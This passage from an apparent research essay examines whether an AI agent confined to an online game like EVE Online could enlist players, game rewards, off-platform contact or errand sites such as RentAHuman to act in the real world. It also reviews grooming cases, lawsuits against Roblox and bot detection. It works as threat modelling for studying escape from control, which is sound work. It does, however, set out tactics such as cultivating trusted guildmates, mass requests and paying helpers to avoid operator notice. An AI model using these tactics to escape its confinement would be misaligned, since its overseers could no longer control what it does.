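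Players also judge one another by how they act in danger. When a fight goes wrong, a player who could escape alone has a few seconds to decide whether to abandon the others, and they remember what he did. Many players told Yee that they had learned somebody's real character this way. They may have been too confident, since EBank's depositors also thought they knew the man who robbed them.

Surveys can't show whether playing together caused the trust or whether trusting people like to play together. Depping (2018) tested this in an experiment with 34 pairs of strangers, who talked by voice over the internet. Some pairs played a short puzzle game in which they had to rely on each other, while others exchanged personal information in an icebreaker task. The game produced more trust on average. It worked equally well on people who were not very trusting by nature, but the icebreaker worked less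 well on them. In a second experiment, cooperating raised trust compared with competing, and so did playing games in which players depended on each other. Depping measured trust right after a short session, so the experiments show how quickly it can begin but not what the players would have done for each other a month later.

Players seem to place much of this trust in particular people. A study by Lundmark, summarised by MMOGames, found that playing World of Warcraft reduced trust in people generally, though belonging to a guild that fought together partly offset this. Dallas Innovates' *Trust Issues* describes a pilot study at the University of Texas at Dallas in which the players most willing to share personal information were those who enjoyed the social side of games, especially guild members. Players would therefore probably be suspicious of an unexpected message from a stranger, but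 not of one from a guildmate of six months.

A confined agent could do everything that builds trust in these studies. It could heal other players, give them things, stand by them in a fight and take on a role in a guild. It could also be there every day, for longer than the 22 hours a week that Yee reports for the average player of such games, because it has no job or school to attend.

### When the conversation leaves the game

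Friends who meet in a game often start talking somewhere else. Yee quotes a 51-year-old woman who was engaged to a man she had met through her guild. They talked in the game, then by phone, and met in person after about six months. *Playing online videogames*, a study of people with spinal cord injuries, includes a man in Norway who described friends of almost ten years whom he had never met in person. He had been planning to visit a fellow player in another country. An operator therefore can't treat moving a conversation to another service as evidence of wrongdoing, although people with bad intentions do this too.

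When a conversation moves out of a game, the operator loses the controls it has over chat there. Roblox told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that it does not encrypt chat, so its software can search messages for signs of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. Filters block personal information, and users can't send each other pictures or video. If a user reports somebody, Roblox can check the conversation. It can close the offender's account and, in severe cases, block new accounts from the same device.

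Once the two people switch to another company's service, Roblox has a record of the invitation but not of the messages that follow. If the child later reports those messages, Roblox can still ban the person who sent the invitation, but he can keep contacting the child on the other service.

The other service may also let him send photographs and files, make private voice calls, share links to any website and send money. He can stay in touch if the child stops playing the game. The police may have to get records from two companies instead of one. Roblox has agreed to give Nevada's police a contact within an hour when they ask about a possible death or act of terrorism, but it can only hand over its own records.

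A confined agent could not follow a player to the other service. It would have to persuade players in the game, where the operator can read every word. It could ask a friendly player to pass messages to somebody on another service and report the answers, but then it would depend on what the player chose to repeat. Moving the conversation is thus much less useful to an agent than to a human recruiter, unless the agent has a helper who already has accounts on the other service and is willing to take over the conversation.

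### Recruitment for violence

ODNI (2011), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, released a 2008 study that described virtual worlds as "a particularly powerful medium to influence behavior, including offline behavior." The study forecast that adversaries would increasingly use them for propaganda and recruitment. It was meant to stimulate discussion, and the agencies did not endorse it.

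Police now have many cases in which criminals recruited young people online, but games were only one of the places they used. In 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a task force against what it calls violence as a service, in which criminals hire people to carry out assaults and murders. Its work led to 280 arrests in the first year, according to the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests* (2026), which describes recruitment through social media and messaging apps. ABC News (2026) reports that recruiters also look for children as young as 13 on gaming sites.

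Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, told ABC News that violence for hire as a whole was occurring on an "industrial scale." Europol has said, without giving details, that most of the recruitment takes place on social media, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. The agency also lists gamification among the recruiters' methods, according to eucrim's *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*. Some of the connection with games may therefore come from recruiters presenting crimes to teenagers as a kind of challenge, rather than from meeting them in games.

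A hired attack usually takes several people. ASIS International's *Violence as a Service Recruits Young People* sets out the four roles in Europol's analysis:

- The instigator orders the crime and pays for it, usually from another country.
- The recruiter finds somebody to commit it, often through encrypted messaging apps and gaming or chat platforms.
- The enabler arranges tools, transport and payment.
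- The perpetrator carries it out.

An agent in a game could approach people as the recruiter does, but it could not pay them in ordinary money or get them a weapon. A crime organised this way would therefore need at least two outside helpers besides the perpetrator.

Some figures make recruitment sound more common than the evidence supports. Europol found minors involved in more than 70 percent of criminal markets, according to heise online's *Europol warns against recruitment of minors by organized crime*. This means that at least some minors take part in more than 70 percent of the types of crime, such as drug trafficking or online fraud, not that minors commit 70 percent of crimes. The figure also doesn't cover where they were recruited.

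Online fraud is the market on that list closest to what a confined agent would need, because fraudsters use money mules, people who receive money in their own bank accounts and pass it on. But we can't tell from the 70 percent figure how many minors act as mules, let alone how many of those met a fraudster in a game.

Extremist groups use games as well. Luxembourg Police's *Europol-led action against nihilistic violent extremist network "The Com"* (2026) describes a loose network whose members recruit followers and groom victims on social media, messaging apps and gaming platforms, and push them into self-harm. In November 2025, Europol and eight countries searched gaming and gaming-related platforms for extremist material. They referred about 5,400 links to jihadist content and 1,070 links to violent right-wing or terrorist content, according to MCAC's *Europol and partner countries combat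 online radicalisation on gaming platforms*. Nobody knows how many players saw the material or acted on it. Some of the platforms were game-streaming services, which groups had misused to recruit minors, according to heise online's *Europol Action Day Against Radicalization on Gaming Platforms*.

### The lawsuits against Roblox

American states have accused Roblox of letting adults use its games to reach children. Louisiana's attorney general alleged in August 2025 that the platform "lacks safety features to protect children from predators" (CUNY, 2025). By April 2026, more than a dozen states had sued the company or opened investigations (Pluribus News, *More than a dozen states target Roblox over child safety concerns*). At the end of that month, Roblox counted seven states with lawsuits against it (Swift, 2026, *Roblox feels regulatory pain in its pocketbook as age-gating slows growth*).

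Open Class Actions, a website that publicises lawsuits, describes some in which families allege that adults moved children from Roblox to services such as Snapchat and coerced them there into sending explicit images or meeting in person. The families also say that Roblox knew about the danger for years. These are allegations, and the website is not a strong source even for what the lawsuits claim.

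In June 2026, Arkansas sued Roblox and the chat service Discord together, and both companies dispute the allegations (Vrbin, 2026, *Arkansas sues Roblox and Discord, accusing platforms of putting children at risk*). The same month, a Pennsylvania county added the two companies and X to an existing lawsuit (6abc, 2026, *Bucks County District Attorney targets Roblox, Discord, X in child safety lawsuit*). Suing Roblox and Discord together makes sense if the harm began on one service and continued on the other, because a company sued alone could blame what happened on the other service.

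Los Angeles County's lawsuit accuses Roblox of unfair and deceptive business practices that exposed children to sexual content and predators. The lawsuit survived two challenges from the company, according to MyNewsLA's *LACo Avoids 2 Challenges Against Roblox Over Child Exploitation Claims* (2026). The case can continue, but this does not show that the allegations are true.

Roblox settled with Nevada, Alabama and West Virginia in April 2026 for a total of $35.8 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Roblox Settles With Three States For $35.8 Million Over Child Safety* (2026). It also settled with Kansas for $10 million (KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M*) and Mississippi for $14 million (KFBK News Radio's *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million* (2026)), for a total of about $60 million across the five states.

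The settlement money is poor evidence of what happened, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. In the Nevada Attorney General's Office's *Consent Judgment* (2026), a court order whose terms the two sides negotiated, Roblox denies any wrongdoing and the court makes no finding against it. The agreement forbids Roblox to describe any of the money as a penalty, whereas Mississippi's settlement includes $5 million in penalties. But Roblox acknowledges that it made many of the previous year's changes as a direct result of its talks with Nevada.

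Roblox publicly points to those changes. "We have no finish line when it comes to safety," its safety chief, Matt Kaufman, said after the West Virginia settlement. The company spent $208 million on safety and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to CUNY. That total includes the computers that run its games, so it doesn't show how much more Roblox spent on protecting children.

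### Limits on who can talk to whom

Since January 2026, Roblox has required users everywhere to pass a facial age check before they can chat. Software estimates a user's age from their face, and Roblox then limits which strangers they can talk to. The company gave Ofcom the limits for chat within games:

| User's age | Strangers they can chat with |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | Nobody by default; users under 13 if a parent allows it |
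| 9 to 12 | Users under 16 |
| 13 to 15 | Users aged 9 to 17 |
| 16 to 17 | Users aged 13 to 24 |
| 18 and over | Users aged 16 and over |

Two strangers can chat only if each is in the other's age range. A man of 30 can't talk to a girl of 17, but a man of 24 can. Users can also talk to "trusted friends" of any age. According to the Nevada judgment, children under 13 need a parent's consent to add a trusted friend, and older children generally have to scan the friend's code or have their phone number, which is meant to show that the two already know each other.

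A confined agent has no face, so before it could chat on Roblox, someone outside the game would have to pass the facial check for its account.

In laboratory tests, the age-estimation software was wrong by an average of 1.4 years for users under 18. A boy of 15 might easily be classed as 16 and be able to chat with people of 24. This average doesn't show how often the software takes an adult for a child, which is more important. Roblox concedes that people can get around the checks by non-technical means. It monitors how people play for signs that a user is older or younger than the check suggested, and may then ask for another check.

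It is not known whether these measures have reduced harm. Roblox told Ofcom that it had introduced the checks too recently to judge and was "currently assessing" their overall impact. The Nevada judgment requires it to give the state figures on how well its age checks perform, but those reports are confidential. The clearest public effect is slower growth in Roblox's daily users, which Swift reports was due to friction from the checks. Some people evidently stayed away, but it is unclear whether they were predators or just teenagers who lost patience with the checks.

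Roblox must also improve its tools for stopping what the judgment calls "off-platforming," meaning moves to other services. By default, users under 16 will no longer see links to other people's profiles on those services. Filtering is difficult because the filters have to catch the invitation itself, and they can't check messages sent after the conversation has moved. Roblox has agreed to test its filters regularly, but nobody appears to have published how many invitations they catch.

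The service that a conversation moves to can also help. Ofcom (2026) announced in May that Snap, Meta and Roblox had promised new measures against grooming. According to Ofcom's report on the companies' answers, Snap, which runs Snapchat, agreed to default settings that stop unknown adults from contacting children in Britain. Roblox also belongs to Lantern, a programme in which companies share warning signs about users who break child-safety rules. This restores some of the information an operator loses when people switch services, if both companies take part and one of them notices a warning sign.

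These measures mostly protect children from adults. They do little when two adults meet in a game and decide to talk on Discord, which an agent in a game like EVE would encounter more often.

### How often does contact lead to action?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many players recruiters or fraudsters approach, so we can't calculate a success rate. Europol's 280 arrests would amount to one per 100 contacts if recruiters had approached 28,000 young people, but one per 10,000 if they had approached 2.8 million. The arrests also aren't a count of successful recruitments, because they can include recruiters and organisers and they leave out anyone the police didn't catch.

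The EverQuest surveys come closer to giving a rate, because they covered players in general, not just those to whom something had happened. Three percent of the men and 15 percent of the women were dating, engaged to or married to someone they had met in the game. So contact in a game can quite often change people's lives outside it. But both people in those couples wanted the relationship, and it must often have taken months to develop, so far fewer players would commit a crime for a friend they had never met.

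Police and courts record crimes, but nobody records small favours, such as when a player looks something up for a guildmate, posts a message for him or asks a relative to help. The documented cases are a biased sample. They leave out failed attempts at serious crimes, which makes recruitment look easier than it is, and they leave out nearly all the harmless requests that succeeded.

A low success rate also offers little protection against somebody who can ask many people. If each player has a chance *p* of agreeing and *n* players are asked, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one player in a thousand would agree, asking 100 players would succeed about 10 percent of the time, asking 1,000 about 63 percent and asking 5,000 more than 99 percent. EVE usually has several times that many people logged in at once.

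This calculation assumes that each player decides independently and that the operator does nothing. In practice, players talk to each other, and a single report could get the account banned long before the thousandth request. An agent might do better with a few close friends, who are less likely than strangers to report it. If it had ten, and each had a 5 percent chance of agreeing, it would find a helper about 40 percent of the time. The percentages are invented, but I expect the real ones to depend mostly on what the agent asked for. Most players would refuse to hurt somebody, however long they had known the person asking, but many would probably send an email for a guildmate of six months.

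## Can in-game rewards pay for real-world work?

An agent that cannot cash out could still pay players in game goods, such as a rare ship, for work they do outside the game.

### Project Discovery

Since March 2016, EVE Online's operator has given players in-game rewards for analysing real scientific data in Project Discovery, a minigame within EVE Online. Players first mapped where proteins sit inside human cells, which the game presented as samples from a mysterious enemy. In 2017 they began searching records of stars' brightness for the dips that occur when a planet passes in front of a star. Since 2020 they have sorted immune cells, originally for coronavirus research and later for cancer research.

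The rewards are mostly decorative. Fenris Creations' *EVE Online Launches New Phase of Citizen Science Initiative* lists paint designs for ships and clothing for characters.

EVE Online's *The First Decade of Project Discovery* (2026) reports nearly a billion classifications by more than 1.9 million participants, with a cumulative analysis time of 471 years. If those are calendar years, the average classification took about 15 seconds and the average participant contributed a little over two hours. Destructoid's earlier article *EVE Online’s real-world science project is going unprecedentedly well* reported 18.2 million minutes of work as 163 working years, which is about 35 calendar years.

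The 471 years also don't measure how much time scientists saved. Bouchy, Marmier and Turner's *Encouraging Signals* reports that 77,709 players made 44.4 million classifications of 176,802 light curves in 190 days, or about 250 per curve. Many amateurs who agree may be as reliable as an expert, but an expert would not have looked at each curve 250 times.

Scientists used the results. A paper on the protein work, led by Emma Lundberg of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, appeared in Nature Biotechnology, according to Stanford's Scope blog. The astronomers said players had picked out hundreds of light curves that nobody had thought contained the dip a planet causes. Fenris says researchers have developed two AI models from the players' data on immune cells.

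It is less clear how much the rewards mattered. The astronomers mention that Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers get no game goods, received 50 million classifications in its first year, so many EVE players might have helped without rewards. Others probably took part for the game itself. Destructoid reports that the operator had to rework Project Discovery because a good number of people treated it too much like a game.

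A confined agent could contribute to real research by playing Project Discovery, without having to persuade anybody. But it could not choose the research, because the operator and the scientists picked the questions, built the minigame and collected the answers. A single player's answers also make little difference, since 250 go into each result.

### What an ordinary player can commission

Since May 2025, EVE players have been able to advertise work to each other through a system called Freelance Jobs. A player-run corporation posts a job and sets the reward in ISK. Any player who meets the job's conditions can accept it. The software records what each player contributes and credits the reward automatically.

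EVE Online's *Legion In Focus* (2025) lists the kinds of work that corporations could request at launch: destroying computer-controlled enemies, damaging other players' ships, mining, capturing or defending sites in the game's wars, and insuring ships. The operator added deliveries that July, according to EVE Online's *Freelance Delivery Jobs are Here* (2025). All of these happen inside the game, where the software can check them, and there is no category for real-world tasks such as making a phone call or posting a letter.

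According to patch notes reproduced by nosygamer (2025), advertising a job in *EVE Online* cost 100,000 ISK a day, plus 150,000 a day for each place that broadcast it. The game's operator cut the daily fee by a quarter and the broadcasting fee by a third in December 2025, so a week's advertising from one place now costs 1.225 million ISK. An agent could easily earn that, but a corporation would have to make it a project manager before it could advertise.

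Players can also use a job listing to advertise a deal that the software doesn't enforce. In *Freelance*, a discussion on EVE's forum, a player describes a mining job that paid zero ISK. The corporation wanted miners to send it their ore separately and promised to pay them afterwards. Somebody could advertise real-world work the same way, although there is no published case of it.

Some players offer ISK for real work without using the job system. KillSync's *Join the Project* seeks people to help an independent EVE project with publicity and community relations in return for ISK and perks. The advertisement doesn't show whether anyone has accepted the offer or how much they were paid.

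An agent could make a similar offer in the game's chat, but it could not easily check the work. If it paid a player to phone someone, it would have only the player's word that the call took place. It would do better with work whose results show up in the game, such as recruiting members on an outside forum, where it could pay for each recruit who joined its corporation. It could also split a large job into small ones and stop paying if something seemed wrong, which would give a player who expected more work a reason to be honest.

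### Games that send players to real places

Some games put their rewards at real locations, so players have to travel to collect them. In Pokémon GO, a phone game released in July 2016, players throw virtual balls to catch virtual creatures. They can collect more balls for free by going within about 50 metres of a PokéStop, which is often at a church, park or memorial. A driver passing one at 50 kilometres an hour has about seven seconds to tap the screen.

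In *Death by Pokémon GO*, Faccio and McConnell (2020) studied whether players who did this caused accidents. They obtained nearly 12,000 police reports of crashes in Tippecanoe County, Indiana, from March 2015 to November 2016. They compared the change in crashes within 100 metres of a PokéStop with the change elsewhere in the county. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once, such as the weather.

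In their working paper, Faccio and McConnell found 0.00097 extra crashes per day at each location near a PokéStop, or 134 crashes across 930 locations over 148 days. In the published version, they raised the estimate to 136 crashes, which injured 33 people and killed two, and attributed 48 percent of the county's increase in crashes to the game.

The timing and location of the crashes support this explanation. The effect was greatest within 50 metres of a PokéStop, and it weakened between July and the autumn as people lost interest in the game. The extra crashes could also have come from heavier traffic, if players drove to PokéStops and parked before playing. Faccio and McConnell tested this by comparing PokéStops with Gyms, where players fight battles that take several minutes and are almost impossible to finish while driving past. Crashes increased significantly more near PokéStops than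 near Gyms.

I find the estimate for crashes fairly convincing, but not the one for deaths. The working paper's averages imply that crashes killed only about four people in the whole county after the game's release, so one accident more or less would change the result a lot. Its estimate of extra injuries also fell just short of statistical significance. The map of PokéStops dates from July 2017, a year after the release, so the study may have counted some places as near PokéStops that did not exist yet. The study also covers only one county, which has a large university and is in a state that allowed drivers to play games on their phones. Faccio and McConnell call their nationwide extrapolation of $2 billion to $7.3 billion in costs speculative.

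Drivers seem to have taken these risks for a few virtual balls, without being asked. In November 2016 an update stopped players from using PokéStops while moving faster than 30 miles an hour, according to CGTN's *Pokémon GO and drive caused millions in damages in one county*. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, offered free accident cover to players who visited PokéStops near its Moscow branches (Alcorn, 2016).

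An agent that controlled where rewards appear in such a game could therefore move people around a city, but an agent playing as an ordinary user could not put a PokéStop wherever it liked. In EVE, where locations don't correspond to real streets, it would have to ask a player to go somewhere in the real world and give a reason.

### Hiring strangers for errands

If no player would do a job for game goods, somebody outside the game could hire a stranger. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise errands and pay people to do them. Semafor reported requests to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and to play exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. It also reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

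RentAHuman advertises over 787,000 worker profiles, many more than it has jobs for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on 20 February, when the site already claimed 539,000 workers. These listings offered 12,049 places, because one listing can ask for hundreds of people to do the same thing. The homepage gave the same number as its total of "bounties," the site's word for jobs, so the 11,000 job ads that Semafor reported were probably places too.

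Workers had sent 50,953 applications but seem to have filled only 295 places. The paper also says that 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, which can't be right, since it counts 168 as open and 50 as cancelled. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those recorded no worker. The median price was $25 per worker. About a third of the listings came through connections meant for software, though people may have been responsible for some of them.

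Activity had increased by 31 May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531. Of the 981, 779 were left after excluding advertisements and other posts that offered no task, and almost half of those 779 required someone to act in the physical world.

Only 72 of the 779 listings labelled the requester as an agent or a bot, and these came from 20 names. Three quarters of them were for physical action, compared with 45 percent of listings labelled as human. The labels don't establish who was in charge, and 20 names are too few for a firm comparison. Rival sites were almost empty.

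Nobody has published a reliable count of the jobs that workers have finished and been paid for on RentAHuman. A reporter who spent two days looking for work on the site earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). But the company says in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* that it has used the site to collect data for robotics firms and to help run an AI-managed laundromat.

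Accounts of how RentAHuman's workers get paid have changed over the year. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* said workers received cryptocurrency. By July, payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers, with the site holding the money in escrow, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The lawyer in Iran who wrote the JURIST article could not take jobs because the site did not offer them in his country. He warns that an agent could divide a harmful goal into errands that each look innocent, so no worker would know what he was helping with.

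A confined agent can't open RentAHuman's website or put money into an account there. The site would help it only with spending, the fourth of the five steps from game wealth to a real-world effect. Before that, someone would have to sell the agent's goods, receive the money and agree to spend it as the agent wished. The median payment of $25 equals about 50 million RuneScape gold at the 49.5 cents per million that illicit sellers charged in 2021. Farming that much at a million an hour would take about 50 hours, not counting any fees.

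### Paying in goods or in cash

The same gold might buy more work if the agent gave it directly to a player. A player who bought bonds would have to spend over $70 to get 50 million gold at the lower of the two official prices discussed earlier, $1.45 per million. He might do much more for that gold than a stranger would do for $25. But the agent would have to find a player who wanted the gold and could do the job. It might know nobody in the right city, whereas RentAHuman lists people in more than 100 countries.

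Paying in goods also requires fewer people. The player who does the work can be the only outside helper, and may already trust the agent after months of playing together. Paying in cash requires a buyer for the goods, someone with an account to receive and spend the money, a worker, a payment company and a marketplace. One person could fill several of these roles, but anyone involved could refuse, keep the money or report what was going on.

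The operator, however, can see more of a deal for goods than of a sale for cash. A confined agent can make its offer only through the game's chat, mail or job listings, so the operator has a record of both the request and the payment. According to EVE Online's *Control Access to Your Freelance Jobs* (2025), players can hide a job from chosen rivals, and EVE Online's *Introducing* (2025) explains that the public data feed leaves out jobs with such restrictions. The operator can still see these jobs. In a sale for cash, the operator may see only the transfer of gold, because the helper can arrange the price, the payment and the errand elsewhere.

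The operator may not notice a payment even though it has the record. A corporation that pays a member ISK to design its logo leaves much the same record as an agent that pays for harmful work, and somebody would have to read the messages to tell the two apart.

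## How well do operators detect and stop the trade?

EVE Online's operator bans thousands of accounts a month for botting, hacking and real-money trading, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many sellers escape. A game's records don't include the real-money payment for a sale, so security teams have to watch for players with a history of suspicious trades, according to *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* (2023).

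### What gives a seller away

Operators can look for bots on the player's computer, in network traffic or in their own records. According to *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2016), programs that check the computer work much like antivirus software, and bot makers can easily get around them. Most operators therefore prefer to analyse what each character does on their servers.

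Kang and colleagues tested bot detection on Aion, a fantasy game run by the South Korean company NCSOFT. They had 88 days of records from 2010 for 49,739 characters, and NCSOFT's staff had identified 7,702 of these as bots. Sixty percent of the bots harvested more than 5,000 items a day, while a person could hardly manage 1,000. About half of the bots' actions earned them experience, items or money, compared with a third of people's actions. Bots also engaged in only a few kinds of social contact, whereas people traded, chatted, wrote mail and joined guilds.

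A program that combined measures like these agreed with NCSOFT's list on 96.06 percent of the characters. A program that called every character human would have scored 84.5 percent, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. NCSOFT may also have missed some bots, and if the program flagged one of them, the study would have counted that as a mistake.

Even a bot that plays like a person must eventually hand over its gold. *Show Me Your Account* (2019) therefore classifies characters by their finances, which are recorded however the bot behaves. Other researchers have looked for characters that give away money and get no goods in return.

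A farm with many characters also leaves a pattern in the trading network. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* mapped who gave goods to whom among about 25,600 characters and storage accounts on one server of NCSOFT's game Lineage. Software divided the map into groups that traded mostly among themselves. In some groups, a few characters collected goods from hundreds of others that traded with hardly anyone else. The collectors appeared to be a gold farm's bankers, and the others its farmers.

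NCSOFT had banned 65.6 percent of the characters in the large stars for using bots, 23 percent in the smaller stars, and about 10 percent in the main community of ordinary players. The study also found chains of characters that passed their whole stock to each other in turn. It classed these characters as professional suppliers too, but NCSOFT had banned only 10.6 percent of them, hardly more than among ordinary players. They made their money by buying goods cheaply and reselling them, which a person can do without a bot. Bot bans are therefore a poor test of whether they sold anything for cash.

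As a second test, the researchers compared the weekly number of suspected sales with listings on the two websites that dominated the Korean trade. The correlation was 0.47, so the listings account for about 22 percent of the variation in suspected sales. Other trades between groups showed almost no correlation with the listings. The method evidently detects part of the real trade, but it would be rash to ban a particular player based on it.

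Operators also have payment data, but only for payments made to them. EVE Online's *Team Security* (2022), a review of the previous year, reports that sellers had used stolen cards to buy PLEX for as long as the game had existed. When a cardholder disputes such a charge, the operator learns which account to investigate. An agent that earned its ISK by mining would leave no such payment record.

Players also report each other. In 2021 they sent EVE's operator 137,183 bot reports against 41,651 users, about 376 reports a day. The team that received them had two full-time analysts and two senior support staff, plus programmers it shared with other projects. It promised to look at every report and credited players with catching a "staggering number" of bots and dealers.

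Players' reports of bots vary widely in accuracy. *Friday Bullet Points on Saturday About EVE Online* (wilhelm2451, 2026) describes a chart of the ten players who made the most reports that October. One of them made 1,103 reports, of which 13 concerned actual bots. Another was right 99 percent of the time. Players had reported fewer than half of the bots that the operator banned, so the operator must have found the rest by its own methods.

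### False alarms when bots are rare

Even when a detector is usually right, most of the players it flags can be honest, because honest players far outnumber bots. Suppose a program correctly classifies 96.06 percent of bots and 96.06 percent of people. (This figure is the Aion study's overall accuracy, and the rates for the two groups may differ.) The table applies these rates to a game with 50,000 characters.

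| Share that are bots | Bots caught | Honest players flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 percent, as in Aion | 7,445 | 1,665 | 18 percent |
| 1 percent | 480 | 1,950 | 80 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 48 | 1,968 | 98 percent |

The program is equally accurate in each row. In a game where one character in a hundred is a bot, a player it flags still has an 80 percent chance of being honest. Running it every week increases the number of honest players flagged. A false-alarm rate of only 0.1 percent a week would wrongly flag about 5 percent of honest players in a year if each week's errors fell on players at random.

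Operators can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but then they miss more bots. *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, a study of network traffic in the game Ragnarok Online, offered two versions of its detection method for this reason. The cautious version flagged no real players in the data as bots, while the other flagged players more readily.

NCSOFT's researchers made a similar choice in Son and Kim (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*. They used data from three mobile games, each with about 200,000 daily players, and worked as follows:

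1. Record how many minutes each character took to reach each level, up to level 50.
2. Group characters whose timings were nearly the same. Three or more in a group suggested a bot farm, since people progress irregularly.
3. Give each group's timings to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and ask it to remove any character that looked like a person's.

The grouping flagged about 294 characters a day across the three games, and GPT-4o cut that number to 181. The remaining characters had more similar login patterns, a sign that the same people controlled them. But the study had no independent list of bots, so we can't tell how many of the 181 were honest players or how many of the 113 removed were bots. Son and Kim preferred to miss some bots, partly because banning people on weak evidence often leads to legal disputes.

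An operator can also limit the harm of wrongful bans by making them shorter. In EVE Online's *Security* (2018), the security team cut the ban for a first botting offence from 30 days to three, with a permanent ban for the second. A ban that short does little harm to an honest player, but it does little more to a farmer. In EVE Online's *Monthly Security Report* (2019) for September, the operator threatened immediate and permanent suspension for any botting and warned that offenders would lose all their accounts, which makes a false alarm very harmful to an honest player. By 2026 it was again describing temporary bans for some first offences.

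### EVE Online's ban figures

EVE's operator has published more about enforcement than most. The periods in the table differ in length, and the operator has not always reported the offences separately.

| Period | Hacked accounts | Botting | Real-money trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 896 | 511 | 253 (sellers) |
| From 1 June 2018, in the third-quarter report | 1,469 | 3,388 | 4,953 |
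| From 1 October 2018, in the fourth-quarter report | 2,316 | 4,009 | 2,595 |
| January to June 2019 | 4,385 | 12,446 | 5,101 |
| July 2019 | 301 | 777 | 1,023 |
| September 2019 | 732 | 2,822 | 1,706 |

The February figures come from EVE Online's *Security Update* (2018) for the first quarter, and the next two rows come from the *Security Updates* (2018) for the third and fourth quarters. The game's *Monthly Security Report* (2019) for July covers the first seven months of that year.

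EVE Online's operator banned 70,492 accounts in 2021 but gave no breakdown. MMOHuts' *EVE Online posts February ban numbers* reports that the operator permanently banned more than 4,000 accounts in February 2026, mainly for real-money trading and automation. EVE Online's June 2026 report lists 3,165 bans for botting.

Many of these accounts never entered the game, because offenders use software to create hundreds or thousands at a time and the operator stops the "vast majority" of those before anyone can log in. The operator has not said what share of all bans these mass-created accounts make up. If the other kinds of ban had continued in 2021 at the pace of early 2019, they would have come to about 44,000, leaving some 27,000 mass-created accounts, or 38 percent of the total. That is only a guess, since the other kinds may have increased too.

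Blocking an account before its first login prevents future farming but takes no ISK out of circulation. Counting that block alongside one on a farmer who has been selling for two years makes the total look more impressive than it is.

The division by offence is also rough. A program that floods the chat with advertisements for ISK could count as botting or as selling. A ban for hacking may apply to an account whose owner was the victim, in which case it keeps the thief from using the account while the operator investigates.

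### Why ban counts do not give a catch rate

The number of bans depends on how many offenders there are and what share of them the operator catches. An operator that bans 4,000 accounts in a month may have caught 80 percent of 5,000 offenders or 4 percent of 100,000.

A change in the number of bans is hard to interpret. In the shooting game Delta Force, weekly bans for what its security team calls economic-security violations nearly doubled in five weeks. The team banned 116,764 accounts in the week to 6 September 2026 (Kicevski (2026), in *Delta Force Reports 1,419 10-Year Bans*), 151,298 three weeks later (Kicevski (2026), in *Delta Force Issued 151,298 Economic-Security Account Bans*), and 222,521 in the week to 11 October (Kicevski (2026), in *Delta Force Issued 222,521 Economic-Security Account Bans for Oct. 5-11, 2026*). Cheating may have increased, detection may have improved, or the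 same people may have kept opening new accounts.

One person can also hold many of the banned accounts. A player who replied to EVE Online's *Security Update* (2018) for the second quarter pointed out that if each offender had 50 accounts, the botting bans it announced would represent only 85 people. In its report for July 2019, the operator described banning a single corporation of more than 250 members, almost all of them bots. If it counted those bans in July, they made up about a third of that month's botting total.

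Many offenders return after being banned. About a third of the 1,800 accounts that the operator banned for botting in January 2018 belonged to repeat offenders. Late that year, the operator compared the work to fighting a hydra, as it was again dealing with groups it had last removed in September.

The number of bans also depends on how many staff are looking for the trade. The Nosy Gamer reported that Fenris Creations announced 25 job cuts in Reykjavik at the end of November 2026, on top of nine earlier that month. It is unclear whether any were in security. If they were, bans could fall even if the trade stayed the same.

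An operator could estimate how many bots it misses by comparing lists from two detection methods. Suppose its software finds 1,000 bots, players report 600, and 300 appear on both lists. The players found 30 percent of the bots the software found. If they also found 30 percent of all bots, there are 2,000 in total. The two lists together contain 1,300 different bots, so both methods missed 700.

Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate is accurate only if the two methods are independent, but a bot that looks human to software probably looks human to players too. The real number missed would then be higher than 700. Even a minimum would be more informative than a ban count, but no operator appears to have published one.

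### The black-market price as a measure

If bans make game money harder to supply, its price on the black market should rise. Unlike ban counts, the price also reflects sellers the operator never identified.

The Nosy Gamer (2018) tracked the price of ISK on Player Auctions, where players sell to each other. The seven-day average rose 38.9 percent, from $4.32 to $6.00 per billion, between the day after Fanfest, EVE's annual convention, and 15 July 2018. In those months the operator began checking passwords against a database of compromised ones, carried out a large wave of bans and deleted 60 bots that traded on the market. A player reported mass bans in several Chinese corporations, one of which had lost more than 200 billion ISK. The operator counted 18,398 bans for botting, hacking and real-money trading between February and mid-July.

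The Nosy Gamer concluded that enforcement had probably played a large role in the rise, but gave two other possible causes. Wars against alliances that rent out territory could have kept sellers from restocking with ISK from bots. Russia's attempts to block the messaging service Telegram could also have cut some players and bots off from the game's servers. All three would have reduced the supply at about the same time.

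Demand may have contributed too. On 14 and 15 July, buyers left reviews for purchases totalling 330 billion ISK (about $2,000), double the usual amount for the month. If a shortage of ISK alone had pushed the price up, sales should have fallen. Two days of reviews are weak evidence, but anyone using the price to judge enforcement also needs to know the quantity sold.

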